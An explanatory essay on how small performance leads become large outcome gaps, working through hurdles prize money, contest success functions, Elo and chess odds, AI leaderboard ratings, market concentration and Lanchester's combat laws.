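# How small performance leads turn into large gaps in outcome, from combat and markets to AI developers

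## What counts as a small lead and a large gap

In many contests, a competitor who is only slightly better than the next one ends up with far more. This happens in sport, war and markets, though the small difference leads to the large one in different ways. Sport is the plainest case, because a clock measures the performance and the rules fix the reward. At the Paris Olympics in August 2024, Masai Russell of the United States won the women's 100 metres hurdles final in 12.33 seconds, and Cyrena Samba-Mayela of France came second in 12.34 (World Athletics, *Russell gets Olympic 100m hurdles gold after close race in Paris*, 2024). The difference was about 0.08 per cent of the race time, and officials needed a photo finish to settle the medals. World Athletics, the sport's international federation, had announced four months earlier that it would pay US$50,000 to every athletics champion in Paris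 and nothing from the same fund to the silver and bronze medallists (World Athletics, 2024).

A performance lead is how far one competitor is ahead on a measure of ability. An outcome gap is the difference in what the competitors end up with, such as territory, income, market share or power. A small lead often does not produce a large or abrupt gap. For example, a baker who works 1 per cent faster than the baker across the street bakes about 1 per cent more bread. Where the lead is small and the gap is large, some mechanism must connect them, such as a prize that depends on finishing place.

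AI systems may improve gradually, with several developers close together in ability, while income and power among those developers become very unequal. Even if technical progress is smooth, one company or state could therefore pull away from the rest. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A developer with a slight lead might take most of the customers, or might gain almost nothing because its rivals copy the improvement within months. The mechanisms known from races, battles and markets each need their own conditions, so evidence that one of them operates among AI developers is only weak evidence that the others do.

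### Three ways to state a lead

Whether a performance lead looks small can depend on whether it is stated as a difference, a ratio or a time. In June 2026, the American Ja'Kobe Tharp set a world record of 12.75 seconds in the men's 110 metres hurdles at the US college championships (World Athletics, *Tharp breaks world 110m hurdles record in Eugene*; SuperSport, *Hurdles record holder Tharp claims first win as professional*, for the date). The old record was 12.80, which Aries Merritt ran in Brussels on 7 September 2012 (World Athletics, *110m Hurdles Men*, 2025).

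The two hurdles records, 12.80 and 12.75 seconds, differ by 0.05 seconds. Their ratio is 1.004, a lead of 0.4 per cent. The lead can also be measured in years, and the best hurdlers in the world took almost fourteen to get from the first record to the second.

The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the level that the leader has now. It depends on the follower's speed of improvement as much as on the distance. If the follower's performance grows at a steady continuous rate g, and the leader is ahead by a ratio r, then

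time lead = ln(r) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose one competitor is twice as good as another. In a field where the follower doubles its performance every four months, the lead is worth four months. In a field where the follower improves by 2 per cent a year, the same lead is worth 35 years. A twofold lead can thus be trivial or close to permanent, and the ratio alone does not show which.

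A time lead, though, is a forecast until the follower has caught up, whereas a ratio or a difference can be calculated from two measurements taken today. In September 2012, nobody could have known from Merritt's time that his lead would be fourteen years. The measure also assumes that the follower keeps its pace, but a follower who learns from the leader may well speed up.

Ratios have a different weakness, since they depend on what one chooses to count. If one system sorts 98 of every 100 documents correctly and another sorts 99, the second gets about 1 per cent more right but makes half as many errors. The error ratio is probably more useful to someone who must check every mistake by hand, and the success ratio to someone who only wants most of the pile sorted.

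### Amplification as an exponent

To compare contests as different as a sprint and a software market, one needs a single number for how strongly the outcome responds to the lead. The simplest choice is an exponent. If two competitors' performances stand in a certain ratio, assume that their outcomes stand in that ratio raised to a power k:

outcome ratio = (performance ratio)^k

The exponent k, called the amplification, is the percentage change in the outcome ratio for each one per cent change in the performance ratio. At k = 1 the outcome is proportional to performance, as with the bakers. At k = 2, a competitor who is 10 per cent better gets 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as much, and at k = 10, 2.59 times as much. When k is below 1, the effect is called damping, and outcomes are closer together than performances.

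| Performance ratio | Outcome ratio, k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.59 |
| 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 57.7 |
| 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1,024 |

For very small leads, the outcome gap is roughly the lead multiplied by k, so a 1 per cent lead at k = 10 gives a gap of about 10 per cent. This approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as the lead grows. With a 10 per cent lead and the same k, it gives a gap of 100 per cent, but the actual gap is 159 per cent.

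If both ratios are known, the exponent k can be calculated by dividing the logarithm of the outcome ratio by the logarithm of the performance ratio. The result depends on how performance is measured. Suppose a system that gets 99 of 100 documents right earns twice as much as one that gets 98 right. If performance is measured by successes, the exponent is about 68, which suggests extreme amplification. If it is measured by errors, the exponent is exactly 1, which means earnings rise in simple proportion to quality. A large exponent may therefore reveal something about the contest, or it may only show that the analyst chose a measure on which the competitors were bound to look alike. An estimate of k means little unless the reader knows what the performance measure is and why the people handing out the rewards would care about it.

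### Jumps and steep curves

The formula fails when prizes depend on rank. In September 2026 the best track athletes competed in Budapest at the first Ultimate Championship, which paid cash instead of medals. In the 110 metres hurdles Tharp beat his compatriot Cordell Tinch by 0.01 seconds and won $150,000 to Tinch's $75,000, according to KSL's *Duplantis, Russell, Ingebrigtsen among those cashing in for $150K at Ultimate Championship* (2026). The Ukrainian sports site Champion's *Представники США посіли весь подіум у бігу на 110 метрів з бар'єрами* (2026) gives the times as 12.94 and 12.95 seconds. The performance ratio was 1.0008 and the outcome ratio was 2, which implies an exponent of about 900.

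On the same evening Russell won the women's hurdles by 0.12 seconds, a very large margin for the event, and also took $150,000. Her lead was about 1 per cent, so the same calculation gives an exponent of about 70. The prize rules were the same for both races and the money did not depend on the margin, so the two exponents reflect only the size of the winning margin.

This is a true jump, because the outcome changes abruptly when one runner passes the other. On a steep curve, the gap in outcome shrinks as the lead does. With k = 10, a lead of 10 per cent gives an outcome ratio of 2.59, a lead of 1 per cent gives 1.10, and a lead of 0.1 per cent gives 1.01. With a rank prize, the gap stays the same however small the lead, as long as the camera can separate the runners. Noah Lyles won the men's 100 metres in Paris in 9.784 seconds, by a margin of 0.005 seconds, according to PBS's *Noah Lyles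 wins 100-meter final by .005 seconds* (2024). He qualified for the same $50,000 as Russell, with half her margin.

A follower on a steep curve gets a better outcome from every improvement, even if it stays second. If the outcome instead jumps at the point where the order changes, the follower gains nothing until it overtakes the leader, and then it gets the entire gain at once.

Many jumps become gradual, however, when one looks at ability instead of a single result, because athletes do not run the same time twice. In Paris, Russell ran 12.53 in her heat, 12.42 in her semi-final, where she finished behind Jasmine Camacho-Quinn of Puerto Rico, and 12.33 in the final, where Camacho-Quinn came third in 12.36. Russell's times varied by 0.20 seconds, twenty times the margin that won her the gold. Some of that spread was surely deliberate, since a favourite can ease off in a heat, but with a spread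 anywhere near that size Samba-Mayela could easily have won a rerun. The prize jumps at the finishing line, but the chance of winning it rises gradually as a runner gets better, and over many races a slightly faster runner earns somewhat more money than a slightly slower one. Whether a contest contains a jump therefore depends partly on whether one considers a single race or, like a coach planning ten seasons, many.

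### One contest and many rounds

A large gap can come from a single contest or build up over many small ones, and the end result may look identical. With k = 10, one contest turns a 10 per cent lead into an outcome ratio of 2.59. A firm that outgrows its rival by 10 per cent in each of ten rounds, with no amplification in any of them, also ends up 2.59 times as large, because both ratios equal 1.1 to the tenth power. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the gap developed. The difference matters to the follower, who in the second case had nine chances to respond before the final round.

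Rounds become more dangerous for the follower when the result of one feeds into the next, as when the winner of a market spends its profits on a better product. If each round raises the performance ratio to a power m, then after n rounds the original ratio has been raised to the power mⁿ. With m = 1.5, which is mild by the standard of the table above, six rounds give an exponent of 11.4 and turn a 10 per cent lead into a ratio of nearly 3. Two more rounds turn it into a ratio of more than 11. With m = 0.5, as when followers copy quickly or the leader runs into diminishing returns, six rounds shrink the same lead to about 0.15 per cent. Over many rounds the lead grows if m is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, so when m is close to 1, a small error in estimating it can reverse the forecast.

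Without feedback, winning one contest doesn't help a competitor win the next. Russell's victory in Budapest was her fourteenth in fourteen races in 2026, but every hurdles race starts with all the runners on the same line. She kept winning because her lead lasted, and a rank prize pays in full each time. If her rivals had caught up over the winter, the fourteen wins would not have protected her in the spring. In a market, earlier wins might protect a company by bringing it cash, customers or data.

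### How much the winner takes

A contest is winner-take-all if the best competitor gets the whole reward, and winner-take-most if the best competitor gets less than everything but a share far larger than its lead. The Paris bonus fund was winner-take-all, with $50,000 for gold and nothing for silver. Budapest was winner-take-most, since Tinch got half of what Tharp got. The federation has committed to paying all three medallists at tiered rates at the 2028 Los Angeles Games, which will move the Olympic bonus from winner-take-all to winner-take-most.

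Whether a contest is winner-take-all depends on which reward one counts. Samba-Mayela got nothing from the Paris prize fund, but she won an Olympic silver, the host nation's first athletics medal of the Games. Someone who calls a market winner-take-all should likewise say whether the loser gets no revenue, no profit, or just no publicity.

For markets, economists and regulators need a measure of how unevenly the whole field has divided the reward, and the usual one is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) works through a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent:

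900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

The index reaches its maximum, 10,000, when one firm has the whole market. Ten firms with a tenth each give 1,000, as the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) shows. The American competition authorities call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, presumes that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves the market highly concentrated. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 800 points, to 3,400. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) shows that lawyers were still using those guidelines in the third quarter of 2026.

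Because the index squares the shares, large firms contribute disproportionately to the score, and modest inequality among a few firms barely changes it. Four equal firms score 2,500, only 100 points below the Department of Justice's uneven example. A market split 70, 10, 10 and 10 scores 5,200.

In a market of two firms, stronger amplification of a lead raises the index. If one firm's product is 10 per cent better and k is 1, the shares are about 52 and 48 per cent and the index is 5,011. If k is 10, the shares are about 72 and 28 per cent and the index is 5,983. Both figures are far above the threshold for high concentration, but two firms with equal shares would already have an index of 5,000. The rise above that value is therefore the useful measure for studying small leads.

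The index also doesn't show which firm leads. If two firms swap shares of 70 and 30 per cent every year, it stays at 5,800, the same as if one of them had led the whole time.

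## How a skill gap becomes a chance of winning

In a race as close as the Paris hurdles final, a slightly faster runner has only a slightly better chance of winning. Economists describe such chances with a contest success function, a formula that turns the competitors' efforts or abilities into their chances of winning. Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying, gave the best-known version in a 1980 paper. If one competitor puts in an effort x and its rival an effort y, the competitor with effort x wins with probability

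p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r, the decisiveness of the contest, sets how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. The odds of winning, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are (x/y)^r. This is the amplification formula again, with the odds as the outcome.

| Lead in effort or ability | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 50.2% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 73.0% |
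| 10 per cent | 52.4% | 54.8% | 72.2% | 99.99% |
| 100 per cent | 66.7% | 80.0% | 99.9% | about 100% |

At r = 1, a side with a 10 per cent lead wins only slightly more than half its contests. At r = 10 it wins almost three in four, and at r = 100 it loses only about once in 14,000.

The exponent r can be read as a measure of luck in the contest, with lower values meaning more luck. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show in *Contest Functions* that the ratio formula follows exactly if the random factors have a particular type of probability distribution. As r falls towards zero, the random factors vary more and the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference.

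As r rises without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize, however small the margin. A contestant's chance of winning jumps from 0 to 1 as their effort passes their rival's. In the classical equations of battlefield attrition, the stronger force also always wins.

### Ratios or differences

In the ratio form only proportions matter, so 11 against 10 gives the same chance as 1,100 against 1,000. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued that the ratio form fits some struggles badly. Under it, a side that puts in nothing loses everything to an opponent who puts in any amount, yet nations surrender and still keep something, because finding and carrying off all the spoils is costly for the victor. He also thought that extra troops help most when two armies are about equal. In the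 ratio form, they help a side most while it is still behind. At r = 3, for example, this happens when it has 79 per cent of its opponent's force.

His alternative depends on the difference between the efforts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − y)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and s sets how much each extra unit of effort counts. With s = 0.04, an effort of 110 against 100 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning, and so does 1,010 against 1,000. A side that makes no effort against an opponent's 100 still has about a 2 per cent chance of winning, or gets about 2 per cent of the prize if it is shared.

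Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles under nearly ideal conditions, with uniform terrain, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to suit fights with refuges, poor information and a victor who tires. Sensible opponents behave differently under the two forms. Under the ratio form, two sides can never both stay unarmed, since the smallest expenditure would raise either one's chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent. Under the difference form, both can stay unarmed if the prize is small enough, and one side may also give up without a fight. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends 66, the second spends nothing, and they split the prize 93 to 7, so a fourfold difference in stakes becomes a fourteenfold difference in shares.

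*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) works out which general properties lead to each formula. Few would dispute that the chances must add up to 1, that more effort must raise one's own chance and lower everyone else's, and that two competitors who swapped efforts would also swap chances. The key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the contest between any two competitors depends only on their own efforts, not on what a third party does. An election breaks this rule if a third candidate draws votes mainly from one of the two front-runners. When all these properties hold, each competitor's chance is its own score divided by the sum of all the scores.

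One further requirement then determines the formula. The ratio form follows if doubling everybody's effort should leave the chances of winning unchanged, and the difference form follows if adding the same amount to everybody's effort should leave them unchanged. By this rough test, campaign budgets probably belong in the ratio form, because it should not matter whether one counts them in dollars or cents.

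Cubel and Sanchez-Pages report that critics still object that the contest success function is too much of a black box because it leaves out how effort produces victory. Economists have filled in the missing steps for some contests. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe in which firms run independent experiments and the firm with the best result takes the whole prize. Every experiment is equally likely to turn out best, so a firm with 11 experiments against a rival's 10 wins with probability 11/21, or 52 per cent. This is the ratio form with r = 1. A small lead can therefore give almost no advantage even when the winner takes the whole prize.

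### How much rivals spend

Decisiveness also affects how hard the competitors try. Let two equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, each choosing its effort to maximise V × p minus what the effort costs. For the competitor with effort x, the best choice is where one more unit of effort brings in exactly what it costs:

V × r × x^(r−1) × y^r / (x^r + y^r)² = 1

Equal rivals make equal efforts, so y can be replaced by x. The left side then reduces to rV/4x, which gives

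x = rV/4

At r = 1 each rival spends a quarter of the prize's value, so together they spend half of it. At r = 2 each spends half, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth and on average gain nothing.

Above r = 2 the solution fails, because each side would spend more than V/2 for an even chance of winning V, and would do better to stay out. But if one side stays out, the other can win with almost no effort, so the first side would then re-enter. No fixed pair of efforts is stable, so the rivals must choose their efforts at random. In the all-pay auction, each picks a bid between 0 and V, with every amount equally likely. A bid of b then wins with probability b/V and brings in b on average, so every bid has an expected profit of zero. The average bid is V/2, so the two rivals together again spend V on average.

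Whether this spending is wasted depends on what it produces. Losing lobbyists leave little of use behind, but a losing laboratory's experiments may be useful to others.

The result also depends on the rivals being equal. Suppose that r = 1 and one side's effort counts ten times as much as the other's. By the same calculation, each side then spends about 8 per cent of V instead of 25, because the weaker side has little chance of winning and the stronger side does not need to spend much to stay ahead. An organiser who wants as much total effort as possible should therefore tilt the contest towards the weaker competitors. Jia and colleagues trace this result through several models.

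### Ratings from results

Nobody can measure a chess player's strength directly, so rating systems estimate it from game results. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each player a strength and assumes that a player's chance of winning is that strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. This is the ratio form with r = 1. Fitting the model to a record of games gives the strengths that best match the results.

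The Elo system, familiar from chess, puts the same curve on a logarithmic scale. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a gap of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 64 per cent, and a gap of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. The expected score depends on the difference between the players' ratings, which is equivalent to depending on the ratio of their strengths because ratings are on a logarithmic scale. A 10 per cent lead in strength is worth about 17 points.

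Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating therefore measures a player's strength relative to others in the same pool, not absolute ability. In early 2026 a chess engine played several hundred games against strong human players who started with a more valuable set of pieces. From those same games, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives the engine a performance rating of 2,582 on the international chess federation's scale for fast games, 2,860 on the website Lichess and 3,036 on the website Chess.com.

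### Repetition

A small edge in each game becomes a larger edge in a match that goes to whoever wins the most games. A player with a 55 per cent chance in each game wins a best-of-seven match 61 per cent of the time, a best-of-101 84 per cent of the time and a best-of-1,001 99.9 per cent of the time. If a single game has r = 1, the best-of-seven is equivalent to a single contest with r of about 2.2, and the best-of-101 to one with r of about 8.4. For small edges, this effective r grows roughly with the square root of the number of games, so doubling it takes about four times as many games.

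A single prize at the end amplifies the skill gap. If each of the 101 games had its own prize, the stronger player would collect about 55 per cent of the money, and playing more games would only make that share more predictable. The calculation also assumes that the games are independent and that the weaker player doesn't learn from the early ones.

A chess game is a long series of small contests, with dozens of chances for one side to choose a slightly better move. This may be why skill gaps in chess lead to lopsided results, since a lucky move matters less when many others follow.

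### Luck, draws and head starts

Repetition can work against the stronger player when the rounds don't start level. Suppose the rules double the weaker side's odds in every round. The stronger side then needs a skill ratio of 2^(1/r) just to be even, which is a 100 per cent lead at r = 1 and 7 per cent at r = 10. A player with a 10 per cent lead at r = 1 wins only 35 per cent of rounds and, because repetition amplifies the weaker side's head start, about one best-of-101 match in a thousand.

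Draws also reduce the stronger player's advantage, though more mildly. If a draw is about as likely as a win for either side, a player with a 10 per cent lead at r = 1 has an expected score of 51.6 per cent instead of 52.4 per cent. A weaker player who can force draws therefore improves their expected score.

Chess players have long used head starts, called odds, to make games between unequal players interesting. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blogger writing as titotal measured how much odds help against Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3,549. His own rating was about 1,100, so by the Elo formula he should win about one game in 1.3 million without odds.

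| Stockfish starts without | Material advantage for the human | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A rook | 14% | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| A queen | 30% | about 90% |

With the extra queen he lost one game in ten, mainly because he avoided blunders and traded off pieces until little remained but his advantage. He judged that playing with the queen was equivalent to a rating of about 3,900, so it made up for some 2,800 points of skill. The samples are small (the figure for two bishops seems to rest on four games), but the handicap let a casual player beat the engine repeatedly, so it clearly overcame the forecast odds of one in a million.

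The same head start is worth less to a weaker player. titotal quotes the chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, perhaps 600 to a good club player and 50 to an average eight-year-old. Children lose pieces so often that an extra one hardly matters. A contest formula that gives the favoured side a fixed bonus therefore leaves out the effect of skill on the size of the advantage.

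The chance of winning also depends on the opponent. Several developers outside the regular Leela Chess Zero project have adapted its engine to play from lost positions by exploiting typical human mistakes, which Stockfish was not designed to do. Kaufman, who runs these versions on his home computers, offered $300 in 2026 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive fast games in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. The engine scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 to 14.

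The engine did much worse when humans had more time to think. Its performance rating fell by more than a hundred points when they got an extra second per move, though by then many of them had practised against it. At a tournament in Jerusalem, the engine gave odds of two knights and won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1,743 according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). That was far below its results in faster games, although five games is a small sample.

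Results from public games probably also overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests two possible reasons. People who start winning switch to a smaller head start or stop playing, while those who lose keep trying. People may also match the engine's speed and play worse than usual.

### Head-to-head ratings of AI models

AI models get ratings much as chess players do. Arena, a website launched as Chatbot Arena by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, lets anyone enter a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer, and Arena turns the votes into ratings on an Elo-style scale. By September 2025, it had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, according to Contrary Research.

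*AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the text ranking in the last week of November 2026, with 1,527 points. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had 1,520. The 7-point gap implies that users would prefer Carbon's answer to Argon's about 51 times in 100. They would choose Carbon about 52 times in 100 over Meta's best model (1,512 points), 53 times over Anthropic's best (1,507), and 54 times over the tenth-ranked model (1,501).

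These edges are tiny, and it takes many votes to detect them. With a 51 per cent chance of winning each vote, the better model has a majority only 58 per cent of the time after 101 votes, and 98 per cent of the time after 10,001. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating, based on 4,255 votes, had a margin of error of plus or minus 10 points, which was wider than its lead. IT之家 treats gaps within the margin of error as ties. A customer who always picks the top-ranked model ignores this uncertainty, so a model preferred in 51 per cent of votes gets chosen every time.

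The order at the top had also changed within three months. In early September, two Anthropic models led with 1,507 and 1,505 points (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). By mid-October, Gemini 4 Argon was 18 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (IT之家, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). With that lead, it would still be expected to win only 53 of 100 votes between the two.

Large differences in ability also look modest in these votes. Arena lists Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, at 1,305 points, 222 below the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. By the Elo formula, it would still win more than one in five votes between the two. Many prompts are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, so voters choose by taste. Harder work separates the models more. In the November web development ranking, Anthropic's best model had 1,822 points and Google's had 1,769, so Anthropic's would be expected to win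 58 of 100 votes between them.

Private testing is one of several flaws that make the small gaps even less trustworthy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon had benefited from extensive private testing on the site. A developer could test many variants of a model before release and publish only the one that scored highest. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. With a margin of plus or minus 10 points, the best of ten identical variants would on average score about 8 points too high, which is more than the current gap between first and second place. Later votes on the released model should gradually remove this advantage, but the early ranking gets the publicity.

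The site also showed voters proprietary models more often than open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. It removed fewer proprietary models from the comparison, too. Both practices gave proprietary developers more data on what Arena's users like. Removals also make the rankings less reliable, because the Bradley-Terry model uses results against shared opponents to rank two models that have rarely met, and those links weaken as models leave. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) of LMArena, as the site was then called, reports that common pairings now count for less, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties. This reweighting addresses uneven sampling but not private testing.

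A more basic limitation is that votes measure what people like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings capture how persuasive an answer is to typical users on typical queries, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. Small differences could grow over long tasks. Suppose one model gets 99 per cent of steps right and another 99.5 per cent. A user comparing single answers would struggle to tell them apart, but if a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the better model finishes 61 per cent of its jobs and the other 37 per cent.

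## Combat: Lanchester's linear and square laws

In a gun battle, the side with a few more soldiers weakens its opponent faster, and the weakened opponent then shoots back less, whereas a hurdler who is slightly ahead does nothing to slow the others down. M. Osipov, in a Russian military journal in 1915, and the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, in a 1916 book on aircraft in war, independently worked out equations for this effect. The equations are named after Lanchester, and many of the US Army's combat simulations still used modified versions of them in 2017.

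### Aimed fire

Suppose that Red has A soldiers and Blue has B. Every soldier can see the enemy, aims at one target at a time and picks a new target when the old one falls. Each Red soldier puts α Blue soldiers out of action per hour, and each Blue soldier puts β Red soldiers out of action per hour. Each side's losses then depend only on how many people are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

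Here dA/dt is the rate at which Red's numbers change, and the minus sign means that they fall. Multiplying the equation for Red by αA and the equation for Blue by βB gives the same right-hand side, −αβAB, in both cases. It follows that αA² and βB² always fall at the same speed, so the difference between them never changes:

αA² − βB² = constant

This is the square law. If the constant is positive, Red still has soldiers when Blue has none. The quantity αA² therefore acts as Red's fighting strength, and the side with the greater strength wins.

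Suppose 110 soldiers fight 100 with equal weapons and skill. Under the square law, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant throughout the battle. Here it is 12,100 − 10,000 = 2,100. If the battle goes on until the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side still has about 46 soldiers, the square root of 2,100, and has lost about 64.

Most of this gap opens late in the battle. The ratio of the larger force to the smaller starts at 1.10. When the smaller side is down to 50 soldiers, the larger still has 68, a ratio of 1.36. When the smaller side has 20, the larger has 50, and the ratio is 2.5.

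### Duels and area fire

Lanchester contrasted this with ancient combat, in which a soldier with a spear could fight only one opponent at a time while extra soldiers waited behind the line. This gives the linear law, under which αA − βB stays constant during the battle. If the two sides fight equally well, they lose soldiers one for one, and the larger army's survivors equal its initial lead in numbers. The army of 110 therefore ends with 10 survivors instead of 46.

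Firing blindly into an area leads to the same law. Gunners who cannot see their targets hit more of them when the enemy packs the area more densely, so Red's losses depend on its own numbers as well as Blue's:

dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

In un-aimed fire, the larger force fires more shells but also offers more targets, and with equal weapons the two effects cancel exactly. Popular explanations sometimes swap the linear and square laws. For example, *Geek of the week*, on the Australian defence blog The Strategist, applies the square law to un-aimed fire in its appendix.

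The table shows how many soldiers the larger side has left after it has destroyed an equally skilled force of 100.

| Larger side starts with | Left under the linear law | Left under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 14 |
| 110 | 10 | 46 |
| 150 | 50 | 112 |
| 200 | 100 | 173 |
| 300 | 200 | 283 |

Under both laws, the larger of two equally skilled armies always wins a fight to the finish, however small its lead, so an army's outcome jumps from defeat to victory as its size passes its opponent's. The laws differ in how much of the winning army survives. For small leads under the square law, the surviving share is roughly the square root of twice the lead, so an army with a 1 per cent lead keeps about 14 per cent of its troops.

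In real combat, hits depend partly on luck, which makes the jump less abrupt. If every soldier still standing is equally likely to score the next hit, 101 soldiers beat 100 about 55 per cent of the time, and 110 beat 100 about 88 per cent of the time. These odds correspond to a decisiveness of about 20, which rises to about 60 for armies ten times as large.

### Numbers against quality

In the expression αA², numbers are squared but quality is not. Ten per cent more soldiers raise fighting strength by 21 per cent, whereas soldiers who shoot 10 per cent better raise it by 10 per cent. In the terms used above, the amplification is 2 for numbers and 1 for quality. A force outnumbered two to one needs four times the quality to match its opponent, and one outnumbered three to one needs nine times the quality.

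Under the square law, numbers count for more than quality because an additional soldier both shoots and gives the enemy another target, which spreads the enemy's fire more thinly. A better rifle only improves the shooting. Armour that halves the rate at which the enemy disables its wearers also improves quality, and its effect multiplies with the rifle's. Soldiers who shoot twice as well and are twice as hard to disable have a fourfold advantage in quality, enough to match an enemy with twice their number.

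Because strength depends on the square of the numbers in the same fight, splitting a force weakens it. If the 110 soldiers arrive in two groups of 55, the 100 defeat the first group with about 84 left, then defeat the second with about 63 left. Lanchester applied this to Nelson's plan for Trafalgar, which assumed 40 British ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. In a single engagement, the British would have been well behind, with a strength of 1,600 against 2,116. Nelson planned to attack one half of the enemy line with 32 ships while 8 kept the other half busy. The squares then add up to 32² + 8² = 1,088 for the British and 23² + 23² = 1,058 for their opponents, a narrow British advantage.

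The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines, among other things, whether AI will favour quantity or quality in war, and applies the square law to aircraft. Its historical example, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, is the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. RAND estimates that the jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. By the square law, three Mustangs for every jet were enough to cancel that advantage.

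The Americans needed to outnumber the jets three to one in the air battle itself, because the square law counts only aircraft in the same fight. Having three times as many Mustangs in total would not have been enough if the jets could attack them a few at a time. RAND's analysts suggest that 9 to 1 is probably about the largest quality advantage any side can get against a sophisticated opponent.

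ScienceBlog also describes a hypothetical battle between 300 autonomous jets with the same ninefold edge and 950 cheaper drones. The strengths are 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. With 900 drones the sides would be exactly even, and with 850 the jets would win with about 99 left. A change of about 10 per cent in the number of drones therefore changes which side wins.

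In this model, a ninefold edge gives nine kills for every loss only while the two sides are equal in number. The 300 jets shoot down 646 drones, about 2.2 each, before the last jet falls, because a larger swarm shoots the jets down sooner.

ScienceBlog reports that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The price of one J-20 would then buy 4.7 robots, which would offset a quality edge of up to 22 to 1 under the square law but only 4.7 to 1 under the linear law. RAND's ceiling of 9 to 1 lies between the two, so whether to buy many cheap aircraft or a few excellent ones depends on which law describes air combat. A similar choice arises with AI agents, where a developer may be able to run many copies of a weaker model for the price of one stronger one.

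RAND found that cheap uncrewed systems have a growing cost advantage "for some applications" and that the most sophisticated ones still have important roles, a more cautious conclusion than the claim that the swarm always wins. Homeland Security Newswire reprinted these key findings under the report's title.

Under the square law, greater numbers can offset even a quality edge much larger than 9 to 1. The Strategist discusses an earlier RAND analysis in which Chinese aircraft faced a quality disadvantage of 27 to 1. China could cancel it with about five times as many aircraft, since the square root of 27 is 5.2. If China improved its aircraft enough to cut the disadvantage to 9 to 1, it would need only three times as many. The Strategist concludes that China would not have to reach parity in quality, because it could make up the remaining gap with more aircraft.

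### Missile salvos

Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of bullets, each with a small chance of hitting, which nobody can intercept. Anti-ship missiles come in small numbers, usually hit unless someone shoots them down, and do great damage. In 1995 Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model for such battles. In each exchange, both fleets fire at once, and each fleet's defences remove some of the incoming missiles before they do harm:

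Red ships lost = (βB − yA) / w

Here β is the number of accurate missiles that each Blue ship fires, y is the number that each Red ship can intercept, and w is the number of hits needed to put a Red ship out of action. Losses cannot be negative or exceed the size of the fleet. Blue's losses follow from the same formula with the roles reversed.

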